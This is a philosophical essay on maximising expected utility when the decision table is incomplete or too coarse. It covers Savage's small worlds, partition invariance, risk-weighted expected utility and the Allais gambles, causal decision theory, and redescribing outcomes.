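# Maximising Expected Value When the Options Are Incompletely Described

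## Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. Under its central rule, the decision-maker averages the value of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average. To apply the rule, the decision-maker first has to describe the options, their possible outcomes and what those outcomes depend on. A different description can produce a different average.

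### The decision table

The description is usually a table. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the format to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made it standard. The rows are the options, or acts, that the agent can choose. The columns are the states, which are ways the world might be that the agent does not control and that help determine what each option leads to. The states must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Each cell holds an outcome, which is what results from that option in that state.

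The standard example, from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), is making an omelet. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. These three acts and two states (good egg, rotten egg) give six outcomes, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs ruined.

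To get from a table to a choice, the agent needs two sets of numbers. A probability P(s) measures how likely she thinks each state s is. A utility u(a, s) measures how good the outcome of option a in state s is by her own standards, which need not be selfish or financial. The expected utility of an option is then

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

or in words: go along the option's row, multiply each utility by the probability of its column, and add up the results.

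The formula applies the same probabilities to every row, so the choice must not make any of the states more or less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. She cannot use her own lifespan as the state, because quitting changes her odds of a long life. She has to use something her choice doesn't affect, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke.

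### A moth, a cactus and a missing column

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* uses a stylised version of an episode from 1920s Australia. A conservationist cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. Prickly pear, an invasive cactus, is spreading. She can release a moth that might eat it, or keep to the status quo of paying people to uproot it by hand. She thinks the only relevant uncertainty is whether the moth would eat the cactus. Steele and Stefánsson assign no utilities to the outcomes, so the numbers in this table are invented.

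| | Moth would eat the cactus (probability 0.6) | Moth would not eat it (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated: 10 | Cactus thriving, resources wasted: −2 | 5.2 |
| Status quo | Cactus thriving: 0 | Cactus thriving: 0 | 0 |

Releasing the moth scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2, against 0 for carrying on as before. She should release it.

But Steele and Stefánsson point out that she has overlooked the possibility that the moth will eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this state has a probability of 0.15 and that releasing the moth in it is worth −60. The two original states then share the remaining 0.85, and if they keep their old ratio, their probabilities fall to 0.51 and 0.34.

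| | Eats the cactus (0.51) | Eats neither (0.34) | Eats native plants (0.15) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 10 | −2 | −60 | −4.58 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 5.1 − 0.68 − 9 = −4.58, and the choice reverses because the conservationist's first table was missing a column. Her arithmetic was correct the first time, and her view of how good or bad each original outcome is has not changed.

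This depends quite a lot on the numbers. With the damage at −60, any probability above about 8 per cent for the new state reverses the decision. With the damage at −20 and the probability still at 0.15, releasing the moth has an expected utility of 1.42 and remains the better choice. An omission can therefore reverse a decision, though many do not. Keeping the old ratio is also an assumption, since a moth that turns out to eat many kinds of plants may be more likely to eat cactus too.

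The actual moth did wipe out the prickly pear. Steele and Stefánsson note that other animals Australians brought in to control pests were less successful. A single lucky success is poor evidence that the people who released the moth had a complete decision table.

### What the representation theorems prove

The usual justification for maximising this particular average appeals to representation theorems, which *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes as the source of the most compelling arguments for the rule. A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences fit together in certain ways, numbers exist that reproduce them.

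John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one for lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem with four axioms. The agent can rank any two lotteries (completeness). If she ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B (continuity). If she ranks B at least as high as A, she still does when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third lottery (independence). An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does.

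A holiday example from the same entry shows how utilities are assigned. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with temperature scales, but the relative distances between the options are not.

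Savage derived both a utility function and a single probability function over the states from preferences among acts that meet his axioms, without assuming any probabilities at the start. The probabilities come from the idea that people reveal what they think likely by how they would choose to bet. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage's best-known axiom came from the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win.

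In both cases, an agent whose preferences meet the axioms chooses *as if* she were maximising an expectation, though she need not calculate anything. Some theorists think utilities measure real strengths of desire; others, including Savage, treat them as a convenient way of summarising preferences. Thoma adds that an agent who can be represented in this way might also be represented in some other way, so the theorems alone do not show that the numbers match anything in her mind. The theorems' force as advice comes from the axioms. Anyone who accepts the axioms as demands of rationality has to accept that an agent who cannot be represented as a maximiser is in some way irrational.

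The axioms require preferences over the listed items to be consistent, but they don't test whether the table is a good one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the outcomes and their probabilities as given, and Savage takes the set of states and the set of outcomes as given. A conservationist can satisfy every axiom with either two columns or three. Bradley (2014) states plainly in *Decision Theory* that the theory determines which options are rational once the agent has framed the problem as a table, but does not require her to frame it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formal theory also leaves open whose list to use. The states could be all the logically possible ones, the ones some outside modeller recognises, or the ones the decision-maker has thought of.

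Savage considered the objection that his tables might be inadequate. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, he replied, the table needs four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. If the cook wonders what to do about breakfast should the omelet fail, he needs a longer list of acts, with "break into bowl" split into more specific acts such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Savage thought it obvious that this repair works quite generally. It works for any gap that somebody has noticed, but it cannot account for possibilities the cook is unaware of, such as rotten eggs if he has never heard of them.

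### Two distinctions

The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is a condition on her ranking, separate from whether her description of the options is complete. She could rank every option on a list that omits many of those available, or list every available option and be unable to rank half of them.

Many decision theorists doubt that rationality requires completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Bradley goes further and says that reaching a judgement can be a mistake, for instance when decisive information is about to arrive. He defends the weaker requirement that it be possible to complete an agent's existing preferences without contradiction. Savage was tempted to allow incomparable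 options (neither is better, and they are not equally good) but guessed that doing so would be unproductive, removing much of the theory's power for little gain in realism.

The other distinction is between a criterion and a procedure. A criterion is the standard for what makes a choice right, while a procedure is the method an agent uses to decide. Thoma describes this as a distinction between normative and action-guiding uses of the theory, and observes that someone could accept expected utility as a criterion but reject it as a procedure if people are bad at calculating expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb. Savage thought the full procedure absurd for human beings. He wrote that nobody can plan a picnic or play a game of chess by surveying every possible policy in advance, so people confine themselves to simplified problems, which he called "small worlds" and which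 they choose by judgement and experience.

An incomplete description causes different problems for the procedure and the criterion. When following the procedure, a careful calculation from an incomplete table might do worse than a crude rule such as "never release an animal you cannot recapture". For the criterion, it is unclear which table should be used to judge a choice. The conservationist chose rightly according to her own two-column table but wrongly according to the three-column one.

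### How a description falls short

Besides missing a column, a decision table may be too coarse, with a single entry covering outcomes that matter differently. Thoma gives the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. With a 50 per cent chance that the boat is seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 110, and staying home has 100. She then calls her table hopelessly underspecified, because "life on a boat, no storm damage" is very different with money in the bank than without it. Describing the outcomes more fully may eliminate the boat's 10-point lead.

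Whole rows may be missing, as well as whole columns. Steele and Stefánsson mention that the conservationist never thought of a targeted chemical or a different biological control.

A description can also include all the options and states but omit a consideration that bears on their value. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, climate played no part in the decision because the people involved did not know that burning coal would warm the planet. Steele and Stefánsson think the decision was arguably right anyway, though those who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it. Unlike in the moth example, adding the missing consideration strengthens the case for the original choice.

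Finally, the description may be arbitrary. We can describe a 60 per cent chance of success as a 40 per cent chance of failure, and we can list "something goes wrong" as one possibility or split it into five. If the choice changes with the wording or the split, it seems arbitrary too.

Adding detail does not solve all of these problems. Bradley points out that a table with too little detail may omit something that matters, but no real agent could list everything, and doing so would waste effort even if it were possible. A decision about whether to take an umbrella, for example, does not need a column for dust storms on Mars.

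### The case against maximising, and the reply

The case against can be put in five steps.

1. The expected utility of an option depends on the description, and changing the description can change which option comes out on top.
2. The axioms do not pick out the right description.
3. Coming out on top justifies a choice only if the agent has good reason to think that the ranking would survive the addition of what she left out.
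4. In most decisions of any importance the agent has left something out, and she lacks good reason to think that the ranking would survive.
5. So in most decisions of any importance, the fact that an option has the highest expected utility on her description does not justify choosing it.

In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Ken Binmore similarly holds that Bayesian decision theory (maximising expected utility with the agent's own probabilities) is valid only in small worlds, and that the general problem of rational decision needs a different approach. He cites Savage in support.

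The moth example makes the first two steps hard to dispute. The fourth is a claim about what usually happens, and a couple of examples cannot establish it, since the moth example supports it and the Icelandic dam example does not. A defender of maximising will start by disputing the third step, because it makes the standing of a choice depend on things the agent may never have heard of.

1. Rationality can only ask an agent to respond to what she is able to take into account.
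2. She cannot take into account a possibility that she has not conceived of.
3. So the test of her rationality is the description she has, including any suspicion that it is incomplete, which she can enter as a catch-all such as "something else happens".
4. If her preferences over that description meet the axioms, then to choose anything but the option with the highest expected utility is to choose something worse by her own standards.
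5. So she should maximise on the description she has.

Steele and Stefánsson accept something close to the second step when they write that what an agent is unaware of is "forcibly absent" from her reasoning. But they count an agent as unaware of a possibility even when it has merely slipped her mind, and in those cases the first step excuses too much. An engineer who forgets to consider rain has not reached the limits of human thought, since ten more minutes or a colleague's help would have fixed the omission. The fourth step also relies on completeness, which, as noted above, many theorists do not think rationality requires.

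When the agent doesn't suspect the gap, the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. One can then say that the conservationist reasoned well from a bad table. The arguments conflict directly when the agent suspects that her table is bad. A conservationist today knows how some of Australia's other introduced species turned out, so she has good grounds for expecting a nasty surprise but can't say what it will be. On the first argument, that suspicion undermines whatever number she calculates, while on the second it is another input to the calculation, and she still has to find a probability and a utility for it.

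## How coarse a description can be without changing the choice

### Small worlds and the grand world

No decision table lists everything. Even with a column for native plants, the conservationist's table leaves out next year's rainfall and the state of her health. Savage approached this problem through two proverbs. Always following "look before you leap" would mean thinking through everything that might happen before doing anything, while "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving later problems until they arise.

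Savage's theory formalises the principle "look before you leap". Taken to the limit, it would have a person make only one decision in her life, namely how to live. Savage called this procedure "utterly ridiculous" for human beings and the principle behind it "preposterous if carried to extremes", but he still made the principle the subject of his book. He argued that crossing a bridge when you come to it means isolating a problem small enough that you can apply the principle within it.

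Savage calls a decision problem cut out of a larger one a small world, and the full problem, which leaves out nothing relevant, the grand world. Each state of a small world is a set of grand-world states, and its outcomes still contain uncertainty. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. The value of each option depends on events left out of the obvious table, which gives each option a single certain outcome. The convertible is worth more to Jones if he gets the long, warm holiday he hopes for. Either car is a mistake if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the cash, and with high inflation almost any durable good is better than money. "Owning the convertible" is therefore a gamble, and in Savage's terms an outcome in the small world is an act in the grand world. He doubted that anyone could even come close to describing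 an outcome with no uncertainty left in it.

Jones has to describe a gamble with a single number. Whether this changes his choice depends on his decision rule.

### Why expected utility survives lumping

Suppose an agent has a fine list of states and sorts them into cells, so that every state falls into exactly one cell. The probability of a cell B is the sum of the probabilities of the states in it. For each option a, she gives the cell the average utility of the fine outcomes it contains, with each one counting in proportion to its share of the cell's probability:

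u(a, B) = Σ [P(s) / P(B)] · u(a, s), summing over the states s in B

To get the expected utility of a from the coarse table, she multiplies each u(a, B) by P(B) and adds up the results. Multiplying by P(B) cancels the division by P(B) in u(a, B), which leaves the sum of P(s) · u(a, s) over the states in the cell. Adding up the cells gives the sum over all the states, which is the expected utility from the fine table.

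Partition invariance means that lumping outcomes together doesn't change the expected utility, as long as the lumped outcome is assigned their probability-weighted average utility. For example, a gamble with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a probability of one third, has an expected utility of (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. If the two lower outcomes are lumped together, the result has a probability of 2/3 and an average utility of 1/2, so the gamble's expected utility is still 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

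Maximising would lose much of its point if the option with the highest expected value changed from one accurate description to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* observes that coming out on top under one such description would then not be enough to justify choosing an option, because too many options would meet that standard.

### A rule that lumping does disturb

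Some rules for choosing under risk are not partition invariant. The best-known recent example is risk-weighted expected utility, which Lara Buchak defended in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Buchak thinks a rational agent may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread out as well as their average. According to the summary in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026), she argues that an improvement in any possible outcome has to count in a gamble's favour, but need not count in proportion to that outcome's probability.

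In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain that the rule ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst, since the agent is sure to get at least that much. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better of the two and r is a function describing the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's utility, and the agent is averse to risk.

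With r(p) = p², the worst outcome of the same gamble is 0. The chance of getting at least 1 is 2/3, which counts as 4/9, and the chance of getting 2 is 1/3, which counts as 1/9, so the gamble's risk-weighted value is 5/9. If we lump the two lower outcomes together, they form a gamble with a half chance of 0 and a half chance of 1, which has a risk-weighted value of 1/4. The value of the coarse gamble is then 1/4 plus 1/9 of the difference between 1/4 and 2, which is 1/4 + 7/36 = 4/9. Changing only the description has lowered the gamble's value by a fifth.

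Choosing a better number for the lumped outcome doesn't solve this. Using the pair's ordinary average, 1/2, gives a total of 2/3, which is too high. Using 3/8 keeps the total at 5/9, but only because the remaining outcome is better than the pair. If that outcome were −1 instead of 2, the pair would need a value of 1/4. As Easwaran notes, an outcome's weight depends on the chance of getting something better, so nobody can value a bundle of outcomes without looking at the rest of the gamble.

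Buchak accepts that her rule is sensitive in this way, so she restricts it to final outcomes, meaning outcomes whose value to the agent doesn't depend on any further assumptions about the world. In Savage's terms, her rule applies only to the grand world.

### The Allais gambles in the grand world

This restriction is a problem for the strongest example in the rule's favour, a set of four gambles, A to D, that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The table uses Buchak's utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

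| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility, prizes only | Risk-weighted utility, grand world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C: 90% nothing, 10% $5 million | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D: 89% nothing, 11% $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, unless she describes the outcomes differently. Going from A to B means giving up an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Going from D to C is the same trade, so expected utility must change by the same amount in both cases. Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² produces the common preferences, as the third column shows.

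But Thoma and Weisberg point out that the third column is a small-world calculation, which Buchak's restriction rules out. Someone who wins $1 million can still fall ill, get sued or lose it all in a crash. They model this by replacing each prize with a bell curve of utilities. Life without a prize has an average utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, winning $1 million moves the average to 1, and winning $5 million moves it to 2. For a gamble with several prizes, they mix the curves in proportion to the probabilities. In the last column of the table, which gives the results, B now beats A and C still beats D, as they would for an expected utility maximiser.

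With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted utility of a gamble equals the average of the worse result from two independent plays of it. When both plays yield the same prize, the ups and downs of life lower the worse result by about 0.113 on average. When the prizes differ, the ups and downs hardly matter, because the play with the smaller prize nearly always gives the worse result. Two plays of A always yield the same prize, so A loses the full 0.113. Two plays of B do so only about 80 per cent of the time, so B loses about 0.09. A therefore loses about 0.02 more than B, which is greater than its initial lead of 0.0099.

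A standard deviation of 0.2 is already generous to Buchak, since it means the agent is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that her life without the money will turn out worse than she would expect it to be with the money. Thoma and Weisberg found that larger values only increased B's advantage over A. They also tried more extreme risk aversion, replacing p² with higher powers of p. The agent does eventually prefer A to B, but by then she already prefers D to C. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual preferences return for powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9, but at 0.19 they return only for powers between 2.5 and 2.6. An ordinary preference shared by a great many people shouldn't depend on such precise values. Even p² is very cautious, since an agent with that attitude would turn down an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100.

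A defender of the rule might first reply that people see the million as a guaranteed gain and are entitled to stop there. Edward McClennen held a similar view, in which the agent decides how far ahead to look and treats whatever lies beyond as a black box. Thoma and Weisberg answer that the same agent will care about interest rates and illness when she makes other choices, so what she ultimately values would have to change from one choice to the next. The second reply is that the agent has limited time and brainpower, but in that case small-world *expected* utility is the better shortcut. Buchak herself notes that, under plausible assumptions, the two kinds of maximiser make nearly the same choices in the grand world, and expected utility gives the same answer in the small world as in the large one.

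The other reply is that wealth makes people more secure, so the bell curves for larger prizes should be narrower. With standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes, B still scores higher than A, by 0.945 to 0.944. Some other combinations restore the usual preferences, but Thoma and Weisberg found them only with powers between about 2.1 and 2.7 and very small spreads for the two money prizes. They also doubt that financial security is what attracts people to A.

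None of this refutes Buchak's rule, since other risk functions or more realistic bell curves might do better, as Thoma and Weisberg acknowledge. But I think the rule's drawback is that an agent who cares about the spread of outcomes in this way can no longer safely simplify her decision problems.

### When the choice affects the states

Expected utility has a similar problem. The proof above used the same probabilities for every option, but the smoker deciding whether to quit could not do this if she took her own lifespan as the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. With invented numbers, suppose that passing is worth 10, studying reduces the total value by 1, and her probability of passing is 0.9 if she studies and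 0.3 if she does not.

| | Pass | Fail | Expected utility, P(pass) fixed at 0.6 | Expected utility, P(pass) depends on the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 | 5 | 8 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

With a fixed probability of 0.6, idleness has an expected utility of 6 and studying has 5, and idleness would lead by the same margin at any other fixed probability. When the probabilities depend on the option, studying has 8 and idleness has 3. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out a more extreme case, in which the student's states are "things turn out at 10", "things turn out at 9" and so on. If she gives these states fixed probabilities, every option has the same expected utility.

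Richard Jeffrey replaced P(s) with P(s | a), the probability of each state given the option. The cancellation then works for any partition, provided the coarse entries are averages weighted by the same conditional probabilities. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, holds that every decision theory must have this property. Savage's formula is guaranteed to give correct results only when the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, which never happens in real decisions.

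A well-known drawback of Jeffrey's formula is that conditional probabilities reflect evidence as well as causes. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a fondness for staying up late, and staying up late is itself harmless. Staying up late is then evidence of heart disease, so the formula can give it a lower expected value, even though going to bed early would not change whether someone has the gene.

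Lewis kept fixed probabilities but required the states to be "dependency hypotheses", which specify how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. The student might have three such hypotheses: she would pass either way (0.3), she would pass only if she studied (0.6), or she would fail either way (0.1). Studying is then worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. Savage made the same kind of repair to the omelet table when he added separate states for whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. The restriction applies only to these top-level states. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the values Lewis puts in the cells stay the same however the cells are subdivided.

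Joyce wanted a causal theory that works with any partition. To evaluate studying, he uses imaging, which moves the probability of each possibility in which the student doesn't study to the most similar possibilities in which she does. If she idles and fails in one possibility but would have passed by studying, its probability moves to one in which she studies and passes, so the chance of passing comes out at 0.9. Imaging gives an ordinary probability function for each option. If she uses that function both to weight the states and to average within them, the cancellation works as before.

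In Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, an agent's preferences usually don't fix a single probability function. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is still worth building on. Savage gets uniqueness only by assuming that agents have preferences over a wildly implausible range of options, and Jeffrey's theory can also provide it if we place separate requirements on the agent's beliefs.

### Where the averages come from

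The two columns in the conservationist's first table were enough. If the corrected table combines "eats neither" and "eats native plants" under the heading "would not eat the cactus", the combined state has a probability of 0.49, and releasing the moth in it has an average utility of about −19.8. The expected utility of releasing the moth is still −4.58. Her mistake was mostly the −2 she wrote in that cell. Even with her old probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an entry of −19.8 would have given releasing the moth an expected utility of about −1.9, below the status quo.

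But to arrive at −19.8, the average for the whole cell, she would have had to think of the moths that eat native plants, and then she could just as well have given them a column. She wrote −2 because she pictured a moth that ate nothing of importance, and −2 is the right value for that case. The proof derives the coarse table from the fine one, so it doesn't help someone who has only the coarse table.

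Records of similar decisions can partly make up for an incomplete description. An insurer can estimate the average cost of a house fire from past claims, without listing everything that might burn. A conservationist with good records of earlier releases could likewise estimate a realistic value for "release an insect" without knowing what this one will eat. This works for decisions that resemble many earlier ones, but there are no such records for the first release of its kind.

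### When small-world probabilities go wrong

Savage found a subtler problem with his own small worlds. Even when a small world satisfies all his axioms, so that the agent's choices in it reveal a probability function and a utility function, those probabilities may differ from her probabilities in the grand world. The utilities always agree, which he found somewhat surprising.

Suppose Jones thinks there is an even chance that his employer will transfer him to a warm city. A convertible is worth 3 to him there and 1 if he stays where he is, so on average it is worth 2. A bet that pays a convertible if he is transferred and nothing otherwise is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him, the same as a raffle ticket with a 75 per cent chance of a convertible (0.75 × 2). Anyone who infers Jones's beliefs from his bets will therefore conclude that he thinks the transfer is 75 per cent likely. In general, the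 small-world probability of an event is its real probability multiplied by the prize's average value given the event and divided by the prize's overall average value.

As long as Jones stays inside this small world, he ranks his bets correctly, because 0.75 × 2 is also 1.5. He can go wrong when he combines numbers from different sources. If he learns from his employer that the chance is really 50 per cent and multiplies it by his average utility of 2, he will value the bet at 1 and may turn down a good offer.

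The two sets of probabilities agree if the difference in value between the prizes doesn't depend, on average, on the small-world events. Savage was confident of this for a lottery, because the numbers drawn normally don't affect how much someone would enjoy a car. For other cases, he could not find a test that avoided taking the grand world "much too seriously". He thought the danger of being misled was remote but called the lack of a test "ground for caution".

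A Bayesian would tell Jones to split the prize into "convertible in a warm city" and "convertible at home", after which his bets will reveal the right probability. This works only because Jones has noticed that the car's value depends on the transfer.

Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, reach a related result about gambles in different parts of a person's life, or "small worlds". Savage's axioms guarantee that maximising expected utility in a small world is best only if the gambles in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. For example, an employee earns 100 if her firm thrives and nothing if it fails, with even odds. She can take an investment that pays 100 if the firm thrives, or one that pays 100 if it fails. The two investments look equal in a table that leaves out her earnings. If total incomes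 of 0, 100 and 200 have utilities of 0, 10 and 14, the investment that pays when the firm thrives gives her an expected utility of 7, while the one that pays when it fails guarantees her a utility of 10.

Bordley and Hazen show that, without independence, the axioms lead to a nonlinear rule for the small world. Special cases of it include several rules proposed as alternatives to expected utility, among them one based on disappointment and one of Allais's own. This partly helps the Bayesian, because someone who seems to violate expected utility in a narrow table may be obeying it in a wider one, and the obvious remedy is to put the salary in the table. Still, the result follows from Savage's own axioms and counts against maximising within whatever table is available.

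### Games of chance and large worlds

Savage could vouch for his small worlds most confidently when they were lotteries. In *Savage Revisited*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) holds that every expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy, comparing the agent's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The argument may or may not be cogent, and in some cases a different kind of argument is better. On this view, people construct their small worlds, and many of the probabilities and preferences they put in them, rather than simply finding them ready-made. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler similarly suggest that the Bayesian approach could be seen as one elegant but imperfect method among many.

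The standard Bayesian reply is that Savage's axioms require only that an agent's preferences be consistent, whether or not her choice resembles a casino gamble, and that preferences she has constructed can be as consistent as any others. On this view, the fact that people often violate the axioms is no more an argument against them than people's mistakes in logic are an argument against logic. Shafer thinks the facts about how people choose matter more to the axioms than this reply allows. The reply does seem right that inconsistent preferences are a fault wherever they come from. But it doesn't answer Shafer's main point, because preferences can be consistent even when the small world represents the problem badly. The conservationist didn't know every possible result or the value of each, as a gambler at a roulette table does.

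The economist Binmore sets a stricter limit on where Savage's theory applies. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a large world as one where you cannot work out some problems until you reach them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) compares people who apply Savage's theory in large worlds to flat-earthers who insist on using Euclid's geometry for triangles drawn across the globe. Euclid's axioms work very well on a small patch of ground, but that doesn't show that they work for the whole planet.

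Binmore's argument depends on where an agent's probabilities come from. On his reading of Savage, she starts with gut feelings about what she would believe after each possible course of events, finds that they conflict, and revises them until they are consistent. Savage did something like this when he met Allais in Paris and changed his answers to the four gambles after they turned out to be inconsistent. By then the agent has already considered everything she might learn, so updating her probabilities takes no new judgement. If she cannot go through all the possibilities in advance, Binmore argues, she has no reason to keep her old probabilities when something happens that she had never properly thought about, and she would be foolish not to reconsider them.

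Bayesians often reply that the starting point matters little, because agents who update on enough evidence will end up close to the truth. Binmore accepts this where there is a true distribution to sample from, as with repeated rolls of a die, though how quickly agents get there still depends on where they start. He sees no guarantee that a large world has a true distribution. He is also unconvinced by the suggestion that experts should simply think harder, since nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

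Binmore's position is less radical than the comparison with flat-earthers suggests. He does not object to statisticians who start from probabilities that have worked well in similar problems, or to Bayesian methods in game theory, where the rules of the game define a small world. He also reads slightly more into Savage than Savage wrote. Savage's remarks about "preposterous" extremes concern what a human being can carry out, so they limit expected utility as a procedure but give no reason to reject it as a criterion.

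A Bayesian can also object that Binmore draws the line between small and large worlds in the wrong place. Partition invariance means that an agent can leave most of the world out of her table and still choose correctly, provided that her coarse entries are close to the right averages or that one option is far enough ahead for the errors not to matter. Someone choosing between two routes to work is in a large world by Binmore's definition, but a two-line table is enough for her. The conservationist's table was just as short, and she couldn't have told from it that it wasn't enough for her choice.

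## Which features of an outcome the description must include

### The polite guest

A dinner guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for his companion. He takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But he takes the small apple over the big one, because it would be rude to grab the bigger apple.

If the outcomes are pieces of fruit, these preferences run in a circle. The big apple would need a higher utility than the orange, the orange a higher one than the small apple, and the small apple a higher one than the big apple. No utilities can meet all three conditions, so the guest violates transitivity. Yet there seems to be nothing wrong with him, since he likes big apples and has good manners.

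His preferences no longer form a circle if the outcome includes whether he took the bigger of two apples. From best to worst, he then ranks the big apple with no smaller one on the table, the orange, the small apple, and the big apple taken over a smaller one. All three of his choices follow from this ranking.

The two big-apple outcomes need separate descriptions because a single average can't stand for both. Taking the big apple is always rude when the alternative is a small apple, but never rude when the alternative is an orange.

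*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines two related examples from the economist Amartya Sen. In one, a guest takes the middle slice of cake from three, but takes the smallest when the largest is no longer there. No ranking of the slices, transitive or not, produces both choices. In the other, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away if the offer is tea or cocaine. She has learned something about the house from the offer. Her first table was missing a column for what kind of place it was, much as the conservationist's was missing one for native plants. The cake example involves no such hidden fact, and the guest's table needs a fuller account of the outcomes.

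### Too much freedom or too little

Anyone can use the guest's excuse to defend any set of choices, however erratic. If the description of each outcome includes the pair it came from, as in "orange, when the alternative was a small apple", every outcome appears in only one comparison. Transitivity applies only when an agent prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third. That never happens here, so nobody can violate it. In 1968 Howard Raiffa complained about a similar treatment of the Allais gambles that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

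Forbidding such additions classes reasonable people as irrational. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, lists several proposed limits on what can be added. Allais would distinguish outcomes only by their money prizes, which excludes manners. Sen would allow any difference in the world outside the agent's mind, which includes manners but not regret.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different if and only if some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other. Rudeness justifies a preference, so the guest may split "big apple" into two outcomes according to whether taking it is rude, but normally not according to where the fruit is on the table.

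Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay home than visit Rome and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but chooses mountaineering over staying home because he doesn't want to look like a coward. Broome uses him to argue against followers of Hume, who hold that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent with one another:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Any circle of preferences disappears if we divide the outcomes finely enough.
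3. So if every division is legitimate, and an agent may prefer either part to the other, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice.
4. But transitivity must rule out some patterns of choice.
5. So either some divisions are illegitimate, or rationality sometimes requires indifference between the parts.
6. Either restriction condemns some preferences in themselves, however well they fit with the agent's other preferences.
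7. A Humean cannot accept that, so she has to give up either her view or the idea that rationality limits what people choose.

The trouble with Broome's limit is that it makes a theory of consistency depend on judgements about value. To say whether Maurice's choices are consistent, an observer must first decide whether the fear of looking like a coward is a good reason to climb a mountain. Two observers who disagree about that will disagree about his consistency, even if they agree on what he chose.

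Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" could be read more weakly, so that the difference only has to make sense of the choice given a preference that Maurice might have. But then, as the philosopher James Dreier objects, Maurice may not have that preference. If he never noticed that his choices form a cycle, a reason someone else could have given does not make him consistent. Dreier's test is whether the agent actually cares about the difference. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best available limit, although it can be hard to apply.

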